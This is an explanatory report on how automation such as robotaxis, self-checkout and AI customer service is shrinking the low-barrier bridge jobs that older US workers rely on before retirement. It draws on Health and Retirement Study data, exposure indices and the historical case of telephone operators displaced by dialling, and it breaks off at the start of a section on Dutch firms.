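# Automation of low-barrier bridge jobs and what it means for older workers

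## What is a bridge job, and who relies on one?

A bridge job is paid work that someone takes after leaving a long-held main job and before retiring for good. It usually covers a gap in time or money. For example, someone whose main job ends at 58 must wait until 62 for a reduced benefit from Social Security, the US public pension, and until about 67 for a full one. People have long filled such gaps by driving passengers, serving in shops, guarding buildings and answering phones, because employers in these fields hire quickly and ask for few credentials. Machines can now do parts of this work. Companies run robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver, and AI systems handle a growing share of office and customer-service tasks. How much this matters for older workers depends on how many of them use such jobs and what else they could do.

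Changing jobs late in life has become ordinary. In 1983, 70 percent of American men aged 58 to 62 still worked full-time for the employer they had at 50. By 2012 the figure was 44 percent, according to Rutledge, Sass and Ramos-Mercado (2015), in *How Does Occupational Access for Older Workers Differ by Education?*

### Career, bridge, low-barrier and fallback jobs

A career job is a long-held, full-time main job, and each study sets its own minimum hours and years. A low-barrier job is one that newcomers can get quickly, with little training and few credentials. A fallback job is one a person could take at short notice if their current job disappeared, though they may never need to. "Low-barrier" describes the work itself, while "bridge" and "fallback" describe a job's role in a person's life, so the same occupation can be a bridge job for one person and a fallback job for another.

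Independent contractors drive for ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft for different reasons. A 22-year-old may drive as a first job, a 45-year-old whose warehouse has closed may drive while looking for another job, and a 61-year-old who has left a career in sales may drive until the pension starts. An accountant who never drives for an app may still rely on knowing that she could. Her reliance doesn't appear in employment figures, but losing the option could change how long she is willing to wait for a decent offer after a layoff.

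Older entrants share these jobs with people just starting their working lives. In 2025, 46.8 percent of employed women and 37.6 percent of employed men aged 16 to 19 worked in service occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentage of women in service occupations highest among 16- to 19-year-olds* (2026).

### How many career workers take a bridge job

The main American evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that interviews the same people every two years as they age. It began in 1992 with 12,652 people, most of them aged 51 to 61, and adds a new group aged 51 to 56 every six years. By 2018 it held records on about 38,000 people, according to Quinn, Cahill and Giandrea (2018), *Transitions From Career Employment Among Public- and Private-Sector Workers*. The repeated interviews let researchers see what each person does after leaving a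 job, whereas a one-off survey would show only how many people of a given age were working at the time.

*Retirement Patterns of the Early and Middle Baby Boomers* (Cahill, Giandrea and Quinn, 2018) defines a career job as one that takes at least 1,600 hours a year, about 31 a week, and that the person has held for at least ten years. A bridge job is a job with a new employer that begins less than two years after the career job ends. Someone who stops work for at least two years and then returns counts as a re-entrant, and someone who cuts their hours by at least a fifth without changing employer counts as being in phased retirement.

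The study covers only people who were in a career job at their first interview, a little over half of the men and more than a third of the women, because memories of jobs from decades earlier are unreliable. Among men in the original cohort who were not self-employed, 78 percent were still in their career job two years later and 8 percent were in a different job. By 2000, when the men were 59 to 69, only 24 percent were still in their career job, 31 percent were working elsewhere and 44 percent had stopped working. By 2016, 36 percent had moved to a bridge job at some point and 38 percent had gone from their career job to no job. Of the men known to have left their career job, 48 percent took a bridge job, and roughly half of these jobs were part-time. The share who took a bridge job was also 48 percent among women who left, and nearly two-thirds of their bridge jobs were part-time.

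The baby boomers, Americans born between 1946 and 1964, look at first as if they take bridge jobs more often.

| Cohort (year and age at first interview) | Men, to 2016 | Men, first six years | Women, to 2016 | Women, first six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cohort (1992, aged 51–61) | 48% | 58% | 48% | 57% |
| War Babies (1998, aged 51–56) | 50% | 60% | 54% | 64% |
| Early Boomers (2004, aged 51–56) | 52% | 58% | 57% | 61% |
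| Mid Boomers (2010, aged 51–56) | 57% | 57% | 51% | 51% |

*Share of employed career workers who took a bridge job, among those who had left the career job and whose next step is known. The six-year figures for the original cohort cover only members who were 51 to 56 at the start.*

The rise among men, from 48 to 57 percent, is due to timing. The younger cohorts had been observed for fewer years by 2016, so those who had left their career jobs were mostly early leavers, who are the most likely to keep working. When each cohort is measured over the six years after its first interview, the men's shares all fall between 57 and 60 percent. Mid Boomer women stand out at 51 percent, but most of them were still in their career jobs, and the figure is based on fewer than 300 leavers. Cahill and colleagues see no clear break between generations. Early Boomers did begin to leave later than the cohorts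 before them, which the economists connect with the weak job market after 2008.

Other estimates from the same survey are higher. *Down Shifting* (Cahill, Giandrea and Quinn, 2007) followed the original cohort to 2004 and found that 60 percent of both men and women who left career jobs took bridge jobs. It included the self-employed, who take bridge jobs more often than employees (77 percent against 51 percent), and it defined a bridge job slightly differently, as one that was part-time or lasted less than ten years. *Are Traditional Retirements a Thing of the Past?* (Cahill, Giandrea and Quinn) gave an earlier range of one-half to two-thirds, before researchers began to class some late returns to work as re-entry. It is fair to summarize the later work as showing that about half of career employees who leave their jobs take bridge jobs.

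That summary covers only people who have held career jobs, which leaves out many others. In the 2007 count, 73 percent of men in the original cohort had held a full-time career job since turning 50, but only 46 percent of women had. A further 18 percent of men and 31 percent of women had worked since 50 without holding one. Bridge-job statistics don't count these people, although some of them do low-barrier work as their regular job.

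### Does the count include ordinary job changes?

A nurse who leaves one hospital at 56 for a full-time post at another counts as having taken a bridge job because she has a new employer after a career job, though she has arguably just changed jobs. Critics of the bridge-job figures say that many cases are like hers and that the figures therefore overstate how many people are easing out of work.

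To test this, Cahill, Giandrea and Quinn, in *How Does Occupational Status Impact Bridge Job Prevalence?*, studied career workers who had changed employer. They found that 48 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women had also moved to a different broad occupational group. More than three-quarters of the job-changers had switched occupational group, moved from full-time to part-time hours, or both. The rest, who stayed full-time in the same kind of work, resembled bridge-job takers more than they resembled people still in their career jobs.

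Most of the leavers counted as having a bridge job met at least one of the two conditions. Excluding those who met neither would cut the share of leavers with a bridge job from about half to a little under 40 percent, which is still a large minority. The argument from resemblance is weaker, because two groups can be similar in age, health and pension while one is easing into retirement and the other has only moved to a better employer.

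Oh and Moen (2023) used the same survey in *Bridge Jobs as Paths to Working Longer* and found that many older workers who left their employer or went part-time regarded themselves as partly or fully retired, whereas those who switched occupation did not. An economist may therefore see a 59-year-old who leaves an office job to drive a delivery van as a clear case of bridge work, while the driver may not feel retired at all. For the effects of automation, how workers describe themselves matters less than the fact that they had to get hired somewhere new late in working life.

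### Choosing a bridge job and being pushed into one

Some people take a bridge job because they like working, want shorter hours or have a pension that rewards leaving the career job early. Others have lost the career job, or can no longer do it, and need the pay. *Bridge Employment or Encore Career?* (Oh, 2023) sorts late-career job changes by whether the person left the career job willingly and how long they kept working afterwards. Most studies of how common bridge jobs are don't make this distinction and have to infer motive from circumstances.

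In the 2007 study, about seven in ten men who earned under $6 an hour took a bridge job after their career job, as did a similar share of those who earned over $50, compared with 49 percent of those who earned $10 to $20. Cahill and colleagues think the low earners had to work and the high earners wanted to. That is plausible, though wages are weak evidence of motive. Pension and health insurance figures also suggest that some people take bridge jobs out of need. Among men who left a career job, 46 percent of those with a traditional pension, which pays a set income for life, took a bridge job, compared with 66 percent of those with no pension. About three-quarters of people whose career job came without health insurance went on to another job, compared with about half of those who had it.

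Differences by health and education suggest that need alone does not explain who takes a bridge job. Around 60 percent of those in very good or excellent health took one, compared with more than 40 percent of those in fair or poor health. Poor health increases the need for money but also makes it harder to earn. College graduates took bridge jobs somewhat more often than others. Among people in poor health, Early Boomers took them more often than the original cohort did (49 percent against 37 percent for men), although the boomers were also younger when they left their career jobs.

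*Does Bridge Employment Mitigate or Exacerbate Inequalities Later in Life?* (Cahill, Giandrea and colleagues, 2021) tracked household wealth over 26 years of the survey. Overall, bridge jobs neither widened nor narrowed the wealth gap among former career workers. But the gap grew among those who moved to a bridge job at older ages, which is consistent with that group including both people who could not afford to stop working and people who had no financial need to continue.

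The 2025 review *Barriers and Facilitators of Older Workers' Abilities to Obtain and Maintain Employment* reports that leaving a career job involuntarily also lowers the chance of finding a bridge job, while having held a high-status or supervisory post raises it. The review counts only paid work alongside a pension as a bridge job, a narrower definition than the one used above. Displaced workers, who lost their jobs because the employer closed, shrank or cut the position, are therefore underrepresented in bridge-job figures relative to their need. Low-barrier jobs matter most to this group because they require the least from applicants with no recent references in the field.

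Surveys of people already in bridge jobs can mislead on this point. In 2004, 95 percent of respondents agreed that they enjoyed going to work, including those in low-paid jobs. The respondents were aged 63 to 73 and still employed, and Cahill and colleagues note that those who had given up or never found a job might have answered differently.

### How the options narrow after 50

None of these studies shows what kind of job people move into. A retired engineer's consultancy and a night shift at a warehouse gate both count as bridge jobs. Researchers at Boston College have examined the range of jobs open to older applicants by comparing the jobs that older and younger job-changers take.

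Rutledge and colleagues use a hiring ratio, which is the share of newly hired older workers who entered a given occupation divided by the same share for workers aged 30 to 49 of the same sex and education. For example, 3 of 2,995 college-educated women hired in their early 50s became veterinarians, about 0.10 percent, compared with 0.11 percent of the younger women, for a ratio of 0.88. A ratio near 1 means that age makes little difference. The economists call an occupation with a ratio of 2 or more an "old-person" job. Taxi drivers and security guards were among the occupations that skewed older, while roofers, glaziers and medical scientists were among those in which older people were seldom hired.

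Rutledge, Sass and Ramos-Mercado (2016), in *How Job Options Narrow for Older Workers by Socioeconomic Status*, found that 3.6 percent of job-changers in their early 50s took old-person jobs, compared with 12.6 percent in their late 50s and 22.2 percent in their early 60s. The data cover people in US surveys from 1996 to 2012 who had started with their employer within the previous five years.

Job options narrow earlier for men without any college education. Among men who changed jobs in their late 50s, 38 percent of those without college went into occupations that hired older and younger men about equally, compared with 43 percent of those with some college. By their early 60s, the shares were similar. Between the late 1990s and 2008–12, options broadened for every group of older job-changers except less-educated men in their late 50s. In 2008–12, 16.3 percent of male job-changers aged 50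 to 64 without college went into old-person jobs, compared with 8.9 percent of those with some college.

The figures for women are far lower, 1.3 percent without college and 3.3 percent with it, but older women may still have few good jobs to choose from. The ratio compares each group with its own younger members, so if women of 35 and women of 60 without college both mostly find work in shops, offices and care, it stays near 1 however few jobs are open to them.

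Old-person jobs paid about 7 percent less per hour than other jobs for workers in their late 50s and 6 percent less for those in their early 60s. The gap disappeared when the economists adjusted for the skills and conditions of each job, which suggests that employers do not pay less for comparable work in occupations that hire older people. But a 58-year-old who cannot get a better-paid kind of job still earns the lower wage. All of these figures also leave out applicants who found no work, and Rutledge and colleagues warn that they probably make prospects for less-educated workers look better than they are.

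*What Jobs Do Employers Want Older Workers to Do?* examined postings on RetirementJobs.com, a large American job site for older applicants. Some of the jobs paid decently, but those that employers aimed at older workers tended to be part-time, of low quality and without benefits. Such work may suit someone filling a gap before a pension, but not someone who needs health insurance at 60.

### The low-barrier jobs with the oldest workers

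About 38 million employed Americans, 23 percent of the total, were 55 or older in 2025. By then, the number aged 65 and over had risen from 8.0 million in 2014 to 11.4 million, according to *Nearly 1 in 4 Workers Is Over 55* (2026), an article on Athens CEO, a local business site in Georgia. The list below covers driving, cleaning, care, security, food and seasonal tax work. Its figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual tables, which begin with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, except for the age shares of bus drivers, which come from Athens CEO. The site's figures for other occupations match the Bureau's.

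| Occupation, 2025 | Employed | Aged 55 and over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus drivers | 210,000 | 109,000 | 52% |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 268,000 | 129,000 | 48% |
| Crossing guards and flaggers | 55,000 | 25,000 | 45% |
| Tax preparers | 134,000 | 47,000 | 35% |
| Home health aides | 726,000 | 241,000 | 33% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 2,341,000 | 769,000 | 33% |
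| Personal care aides | 1,840,000 | 599,000 | 33% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1,392,000 | 441,000 | 32% |
| Security guards and gambling surveillance officers | 962,000 | 242,000 | 25% |
| All occupations | 163,493,000 | 37,979,000 | 23% |
| Food preparation workers | 930,000 | 174,000 | 19% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 959,000 | 50,000 | 5% |

The occupations with the highest shares of older workers are small, and one of them, bus driving, requires a commercial licence, so its barrier to entry is not especially low. Larger numbers of older workers are in cleaning and personal care, where four occupations employ just over two million people aged 55 or older. In fast food, by contrast, two-thirds of workers are under 25.

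These counts include everyone in the job, even people who have been there for decades. A 60-year-old janitor may have started at 58 or at 28, and only the late starter used the job as a bridge. The age table and the hiring ratios can therefore differ, and an occupation can be an important way back into work for people over 55 even if its workforce is not especially old. Security guards are barely older than the workforce as a whole, because the occupation also includes 153,000 people under 25, yet it is among the occupations that have hired disproportionately from older job-changers.

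## Which bridge jobs can machines now do?

Of the jobs people often take late in their working lives, carrying passengers is the only one that machines now do commercially from start to finish. Machines have taken over some tasks in shops, call centres and offices, and staff do the rest. Cleaning and personal care still depend almost entirely on people.

Till and desk jobs employ the most older workers. The seven occupations below employed about 3.2 million Americans aged 55 or over in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. The four large cleaning and care occupations employed just over two million in 2025.

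| Occupation, 2024 | Employed | Aged 55 and over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,197,000 | 468,000 | 39% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1,758,000 | 646,000 | 37% |
| General office clerks | 1,253,000 | 329,000 | 26% |
| Retail salespersons | 2,734,000 | 627,000 | 23% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,632,000 | 523,000 | 20% |
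| Receptionists and information clerks | 1,201,000 | 239,000 | 20% |
| Cashiers | 2,569,000 | 373,000 | 15% |
| All occupations | 161,346,000 | 37,681,000 | 23% |

### Driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a robotaxi service. Passengers order a car through an app, and it drives itself to the pick-up point and then to their destination. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the service covered 15 US cities by the end of October and that the company planned to add 15 more next. Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the previous year's total, and was providing over 400,000 a week by February 2026.

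California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, its highest monthly total so far, according to state data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. On October 14 the company opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), which announced the expansion, quoted the head of a San Diego seniors' foundation on how much older people's independence depends on transport, so older people are among the customers of a service that competes with older drivers.

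Waymo still loses money. Its cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, Hubbard notes. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, though those figures include other businesses. Waymo is funding its expansion with $16 billion it raised from investors in February and $5 billion it borrowed in October. As long as that money lasts, drivers in its cities will face competition whether or not the service makes a profit.

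Many driving jobs involve more than driving. A school bus driver looks after a busload of children, and a driver for disabled passengers helps them in and out. A courier carries the parcel to the door, and 191,000 of the 889,000 American couriers and messengers in 2024 were 55 or over. Robotaxis also serve only certain areas, so drivers in small towns face little direct competition from them. Robotaxi companies need people to clean, charge and repair the cars, but these depot jobs don't let workers start and stop when they like, which is the main attraction of ride-hailing for many older drivers.

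### Shops, call centres and offices

With self-checkout, customers do the cashier's main work of scanning goods and handling payment. One employee can watch over several tills, checking ages for alcohol, correcting mistakes and looking out for theft. The store needs fewer staff hours for the same sales, and the remaining hours involve more standing, walking and confronting people than sitting at a till did. Young people hold most of the jobs at risk, since half of American cashiers are under 26, but the 373,000 older cashiers have fewer alternatives. Shop-floor staff are harder to replace because they fetch, fold, advise and deal with returns, although online shopping also reduces the need for them.

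In customer service, AI systems answer routine calls and chats. They can look up an order, reset a password, change a booking or summarise a call for the employee who handled it. People still deal with disputes, unusual cases and upset or confused customers, partly because someone needs the authority to grant a refund or make an exception. Newcomers used to learn the job on routine calls. If a system takes those calls, a 60-year-old starting in a call centre has to handle difficult ones from the first day.

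Office software now reads invoices, matches them to payments, drafts letters, arranges meetings and takes minutes. A bookkeeping clerk still has to chase missing receipts, question strange payments and take responsibility for the result. Because one clerk can now handle more clients' accounts, employers may stop hiring long before they lay anyone off. A clerk who has kept the books for 20 years may see little change, while a 59-year-old looking for a bridge job in bookkeeping finds no vacancy.

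### Security, tax preparation, cleaning and care

Cameras with detection software can watch a car park or warehouse and alert a guard when someone enters, so one guard in a control room can cover sites that once needed several guards. These systems are least useful where a guard has to turn people away, calm an argument, let in a contractor or deal with a fire alarm in person. Quiet night posts, where the guard sits and watches screens, are the easiest to automate and also best suit people who can't stand for eight hours.

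Tax software has long done the arithmetic for simple returns, and AI systems can now answer many questions that customers once paid a preparer to answer. Preparers keep the clients who have missing records, a small business or a letter from the tax office, and those who would rather have a person do the whole return. New seasonal preparers usually start on simple returns, the ones customers can most easily do themselves.

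Cleaning machines work best on large, flat, open floors, such as those in airports and supermarkets. They can't clean a cluttered bathroom, change a bed or tidy a stairwell at a reasonable cost. In care work, sensors can detect a fall and software can write up notes, but people still do the washing, lifting, feeding and keeping company. Cleaning and care jobs look the safest from automation for now, but they are physically hard. A 62-year-old with bad knees who could have driven a car or answered a phone can't necessarily clean 14 hotel rooms a day, so the people who most needed driving and phone jobs may be unable to do the low-barrier jobs that remain.

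### How an exposure index works

Researchers often compare occupations by exposure, which is how far current AI could do the tasks involved, whether or not anyone loses a job. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) gives each occupation a score from 0 to 100. Digital Planet is a research group at Tufts University in Massachusetts, and its score is a weighted average of three earlier measures:

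- Human and AI raters estimated the share of an occupation's tasks that a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, could speed up by at least half. This measure carries 46 percent of the weight.
- A scoring guide marked how well machine learning suits each work activity. Activities with clear inputs and outputs score well, and those that need dexterity or physical skill score badly. Its weight is 36 percent.
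- A survey matched types of AI to 52 human abilities, such as recognizing speech or exerting sudden strength. Its weight is 18 percent.

An occupation that scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the three measures has a weighted average of about 0.67. If the machine-learning measure does not cover the occupation, Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* drops that measure and averages the other two, which raises the score to 0.72 although the job has not changed. Measures are often missing, since the machine-learning measure covers only 70 percent of occupations and the abilities measure 67 percent.

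The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of measures that best captures the differences among occupations. Digital Planet adds that the result fits its own view of which measure is most informative. But the method uses only the variation in the three measures, so it can't show whether any of them predicts who will lose work.

Web and digital interface designers score 100, computer programmers 97.1 and medical records specialists 94.1. Nursing assistants score 18.2, fast-food and counter workers 14.3 and hospital orderlies 4.2. About a fifth of workers are in occupations that score below 30 and another fifth are in occupations that score above 70, according to *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (2026), from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

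### Why the index misses robotaxis

Drivers appear in neither of Digital Planet's published lists of the 20 most and 20 least exposed occupations, but the three measures behind its scores make a high score unlikely. A language model can't halve the time it takes to drive someone across town, and work that requires physical skill scores lower under the machine-learning guide. All three measures come from studies published between 2018 and 2023, before robotaxis reached most of the cities they now serve.

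Digital Planet separately forecasts job losses over the next two to five years, and in this forecast it deliberately lowers the figure for driving. The forecast starts from records of what people ask two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, to do. Those records don't include robotaxi trips or self-checkout sales.

The researchers then reduce the predicted loss for physical jobs. They use the highest of five ratings of physical work, each from 1 to 5, one of which is the importance of operating vehicles. The published formula cuts an occupation's predicted loss to zero if that highest rating is above 4.75, and to a third if it is between 3.5 and 4.75. Digital Planet names chauffeurs, bus drivers and truck drivers as occupations in which operating vehicles is important.

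The reduction makes sense for a forecast about chatbots. The usage records group tasks into broad categories, and a court officer announcing the judge falls into the same category as a copy editor writing captions. Without the reduction, the officer would seem replaceable because the caption writing is. But the reduction is backwards for predicting the future of driving, because it treats the need to operate a vehicle as protection from automation. The forecast is that transport and warehousing will lose 2.3 percent of jobs, or 165,000, compared with 18.3 percent in the information industry. Digital Planet also calls 38 percent of American workers "AI-proof" and notes that they hold the country's lowest-paid jobs. A displaced office worker who believed that label might choose driving as the safe option.

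Other indices have similar limits. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who once led Tesla's self-driving work, gave 342 occupations exposure scores from 0 to 10 and rated 38 percent of them at 7 or above. *Which Jobs Are at Risk from AI?*, from the Indian think tank CSEP, describes his result as exploratory and not a forecast of job loss, and all exposure scores should be read the same way.

High scores can mislead too. In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, International Monetary Fund economists Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025) separate occupations where AI is likely to replace people from those where it is likely to make them more productive. They find that older workers are more likely than younger ones to already be in the second type, and they expect these workers to gain if they learn the necessary skills.

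Digital Planet is more pessimistic about the same jobs. It projects the heaviest losses where AI helps workers most, because a firm whose staff produce more can hire fewer people. Which view is right depends on whether demand grows as fast as output per worker. Digital Planet's forecast leaves out new jobs, so it doesn't show which is right. Even if the more optimistic view is right, the gains go mainly to people already in the occupation. People entering bridge jobs are new hires, and Digital Planet expects firms to cut hiring first.

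### Fewer jobs, lower pay and changed work

When a machine takes over part of an occupation, employers may cut jobs, pay less for the same work or change the tasks involved. A count of jobs would show only the first. Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi (2026), in *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI*, describe an example of each from interviews with 21 people in India, held between January and March 2025.

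The interviewees were aged 47 to 71 and averaged 57. The study counts anyone over 40 as an older worker. Fourteen already had bridge jobs and seven were moving towards one. They included writers, lawyers, journalists, product managers and university teachers, and earned about $1,100 a month on average, an upper-middle income in India. The researchers recruited them through sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork and chose people who had used generative AI for about two years.

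In the clearest case of lost work, a content strategist who wrote banners and text messages for a marketing team saw his workload fall from 1,000 pieces a month to 650 after the company brought in an AI tool. He believed that managers were giving the rest to the tool. He kept his job, so employment figures would show no change, but a company that needs a third less writing has less reason to hire another writer. In US survey data, the Center for Retirement Research also found that workers over 55 in jobs highly exposed to AI became somewhat more likely to stop working after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

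Pay fell for a freelance writer who had taken up the work after his main career. He used to earn 4 or 5 cents a word, but by the time of the interview, younger writers on the same platform were offering to work for 1 cent, and he doubted that it was worth continuing. One client who did not care about quality asked why he should pay so much for work that AI did for free. These figures compare the writer's past rate with what his rivals asked, so they don't show how far average pay fell, but his case shows how a bridge job can become useless as a source of income while the occupation still exists.

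A former linguist who had become a voice-over artist compared her narration with three synthetic voices and decided that the machines still handled pauses and emphasis badly. Clients wanted the machine voices anyway because they were quick and cheap, so she began correcting synthetic recordings by hand. A researcher who had moved into technical writing had to screen 100 academic papers an hour and used ChatGPT to keep up.

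Some interviewees welcomed the change. A lawyer used ChatGPT to explain American legal forms and took on clients in the United States, a market she did not know. Nayak and colleagues say that long experience helped people like her judge what the AI produced and may protect older workers from relying on it too much. They can't test that idea because they interviewed no younger workers. Everyone they interviewed was working or preparing to work, so the study also shows little about people who gave up. It relies on the interviewees' own accounts and has no comparison group, so some of the falls in work and pay may have had other causes.

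For low-barrier work, the study's largest gap is its sample of professionals, who Nayak and colleagues acknowledge may not resemble older people in informal or low-paid jobs. A cashier or call-centre worker usually has less to fall back on than a freelance writer with savings and many contacts, who can look for another niche. Two of the interviews touch on low-barrier jobs from the employer's side. One participant used AI tools for promotion and social media and saw no need to hire anyone for it. Another, who was thinking of starting a company, planned to have AI agents handle customer support so that she would not have to recruit and train staff.

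## What happened to older workers when earlier machines took their jobs?

In earlier waves of automation, people already working in an occupation usually lost more than people who would have entered it later. Older workers among them tended to lose the most, because they had spent the longest learning the job and found it harder to get hired elsewhere. There were exceptions, including German factories that kept their existing staff after robots were installed. The case researchers can follow most closely is from a century ago.

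### Telephone operators and the switch to dialling

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators at the local exchange connected each call by plugging in a wire. About 2 percent of working women held the job, close to the share of today's workforce employed as cashiers or as customer service representatives. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that about 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

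AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began replacing operators because switchboard work was growing faster than the number of customers, since every existing subscriber might call each new one. Rotary dials let callers make their own connections. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange until the line reached the right telephone. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the final changeover took only a few minutes. AT&T's engineers expected dialing to cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80 percent.

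Local managers chose when to switch to dial telephones, so similar towns switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these gaps in a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in affected and unaffected places. They studied 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. After a switch, the number of young, white, American-born women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover.

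### What became of the operators ten years later

Incumbents, the workers already in an occupation when a new technology arrives, are hard to trace in this period because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from FamilySearch, a website where people attach old records to their ancestors, to follow about 27,000 telephone operators from one census to the next, ten years later. They compared these operators with working women of similar age, background and family status in the same neighbourhood, and checked whether the difference between the two groups changed more in cities that had switched to dialling.

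| Operator's age before the switch | Still a telephone operator | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 | −3 | +6 |
| 21–25 | −8 | −3 | +19 |
| 26 and over | −12 | −8 | +6 |

*Effect of the switch to dialling on operators' situation ten years later, in percentage points. The effects on working at all are too imprecise to distinguish from zero for women under 26, as is the effect on lower-paying work for those aged 26 and over.*

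Older women had the most to lose because many had made the job a career. In cities that kept their switchboards, operators aged 26 and over were about 40 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be operators ten years later, compared with 17 points for those aged 16 to 20. When the job disappeared, women who were no longer working accounted for more than half of the older group's loss in operator jobs. Younger operators who would have worked anyway mostly stayed in work, but more of them moved into worse-paid occupations.

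Few displaced operators moved to another job in the telephone industry or to a private switchboard at a hotel or hospital. Some moved to another city, which was more common among those over 20. The US Department of Labor's Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities in the early 1930s. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, mainly in shops and offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

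"Older" here means 26 or over, and the study covers hardly anyone near retirement. Many women of the time left paid work when they married, which makes the losses look smaller than they would in an occupation where people expected to stay. A 58-year-old today has usually spent longer in one line of work than these women had, so the same difficulties should affect her more, but the operators' records can't show how much more.

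### Why younger women found other work

Young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as those in cities that still used operators. The margin of error is fairly wide, however, and the data only narrowly rule out a fall in employment as large as the whole loss of operator jobs. Among young women in work, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial and typing work rose by 0.5. Those under 21 moved mostly into restaurants, which paid less. Those in their early twenties were more evenly divided between the two kinds of work.

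Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations. Wages in the other jobs did not detectably fall, although the records were too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The new arrivals did not seem to push other groups out of these occupations. Cheaper telephone service can't have created the jobs, because companies usually raised their rates after a switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

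Feigenbaum and Gross favor the explanation that employers found new uses for workers who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. A doctor who could not previously compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out alternatives, so it is less secure than their finding on the operators. The recovery failed in some places. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after a switch, and cities dominated by factories, which mostly employed men, absorbed these women less well.

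The new openings were for young women. Some clerical employers at the time refused to hire married women or dismissed those who married, which would have kept out many older operators.

### How an occupation ages as it shrinks

Telephone operating shifted from younger to older women. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 72 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1910 and 28 percent in 1940. Companies still needed people to handle long-distance and emergency calls, and they gave this more complex work to experienced staff.

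The average age of workers in a shrinking occupation usually rises, as Autor and Dorn (2009) showed in *This Job Is "Getting Old"*. People who have spent years learning the occupation lose much of the value of that experience if they leave, so they stay. Young people see little future in it and go elsewhere, and employers stop recruiting.

Autor and Dorn tested whether an occupation's workforce gets older as the occupation shrinks, using 330 American occupations between 1980 and 2005. The average age of all workers rose by 3.3 years over that time as the baby boomers aged. For each percentage point that an occupation's share of total employment fell, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years. Most of the change came from a falling share of workers under 30.

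They also asked whether occupations made up of routine tasks, which follow fixed rules that software can copy, aged faster. Their index is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an occupation's routine-work score to its manual-work score, each from 0 to 10. An occupation that scores 8 for routine work and 2 for manual work gets about 1.4, and one with the scores reversed gets about −1.4. Six of the ten most routine occupations were clerical or accounting jobs. Occupations one standard deviation above the average on this index aged by roughly an extra half-year.

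A high share of older workers in an occupation can therefore mean that employers like to hire older people or that they have stopped hiring anyone. Bookkeeping, for example, is the kind of occupation that Autor and Dorn found was ageing for lack of recruits. Rutledge and colleagues' hiring ratios are a better guide for someone who needs a bridge job because they count only recent hires.

### Where older workers went when routine jobs disappeared

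Autor and Dorn then compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people live and work. Some zones began with many more routine jobs to lose than others. Autor and Dorn divided all other occupations into a high-paid half, such as professional and technical jobs, and a low-paid half, which included driving, cleaning, home care and security. Jobs in the low-paid half paid about a quarter less per hour than routine jobs.

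When one zone began a decade with 10 percentage points more of its employment in routine jobs than another, the share of its workers aged 55 to 64 in routine jobs fell by 2.5 points more over that decade. The share in low-paid non-routine jobs rose by 3.1 points more, and the share in high-paid non-routine jobs fell by 0.6 points more.

Education did not protect older workers from this drift as it did younger ones. In the same comparison, the share of college-educated workers under 30 in high-paid jobs rose by 1.5 points, and their share in low-paid jobs barely rose. Among college-educated workers aged 55 to 64, the low-paid share rose by 1.5 points and the high-paid share did not rise. Among older workers without college, the low-paid share rose by 4.2 points and the high-paid share fell by 1.9.

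These figures show which jobs grew for older workers as office and factory work contracted. Many were the low-barrier jobs that people now rely on as bridges. Of the ten least routine occupations on Autor and Dorn's list, four were personal services and the rest involved driving. The figures compare the mix of jobs in a place at different dates and don't follow individuals, so they can't show how many clerks became drivers. They also leave out people who gave up work.

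### Dutch firms that automate

Dutch tax and benefit records track workers day by day, while census records cover them only once every ten years. *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) links the Dutch records to a survey of how much companies pay outside specialists for automation. The spending covers systems such as self-service checkouts, warehouse equipment and automated customer service, which are closer than factory robots to the automation that threatens today's bridge jobs.

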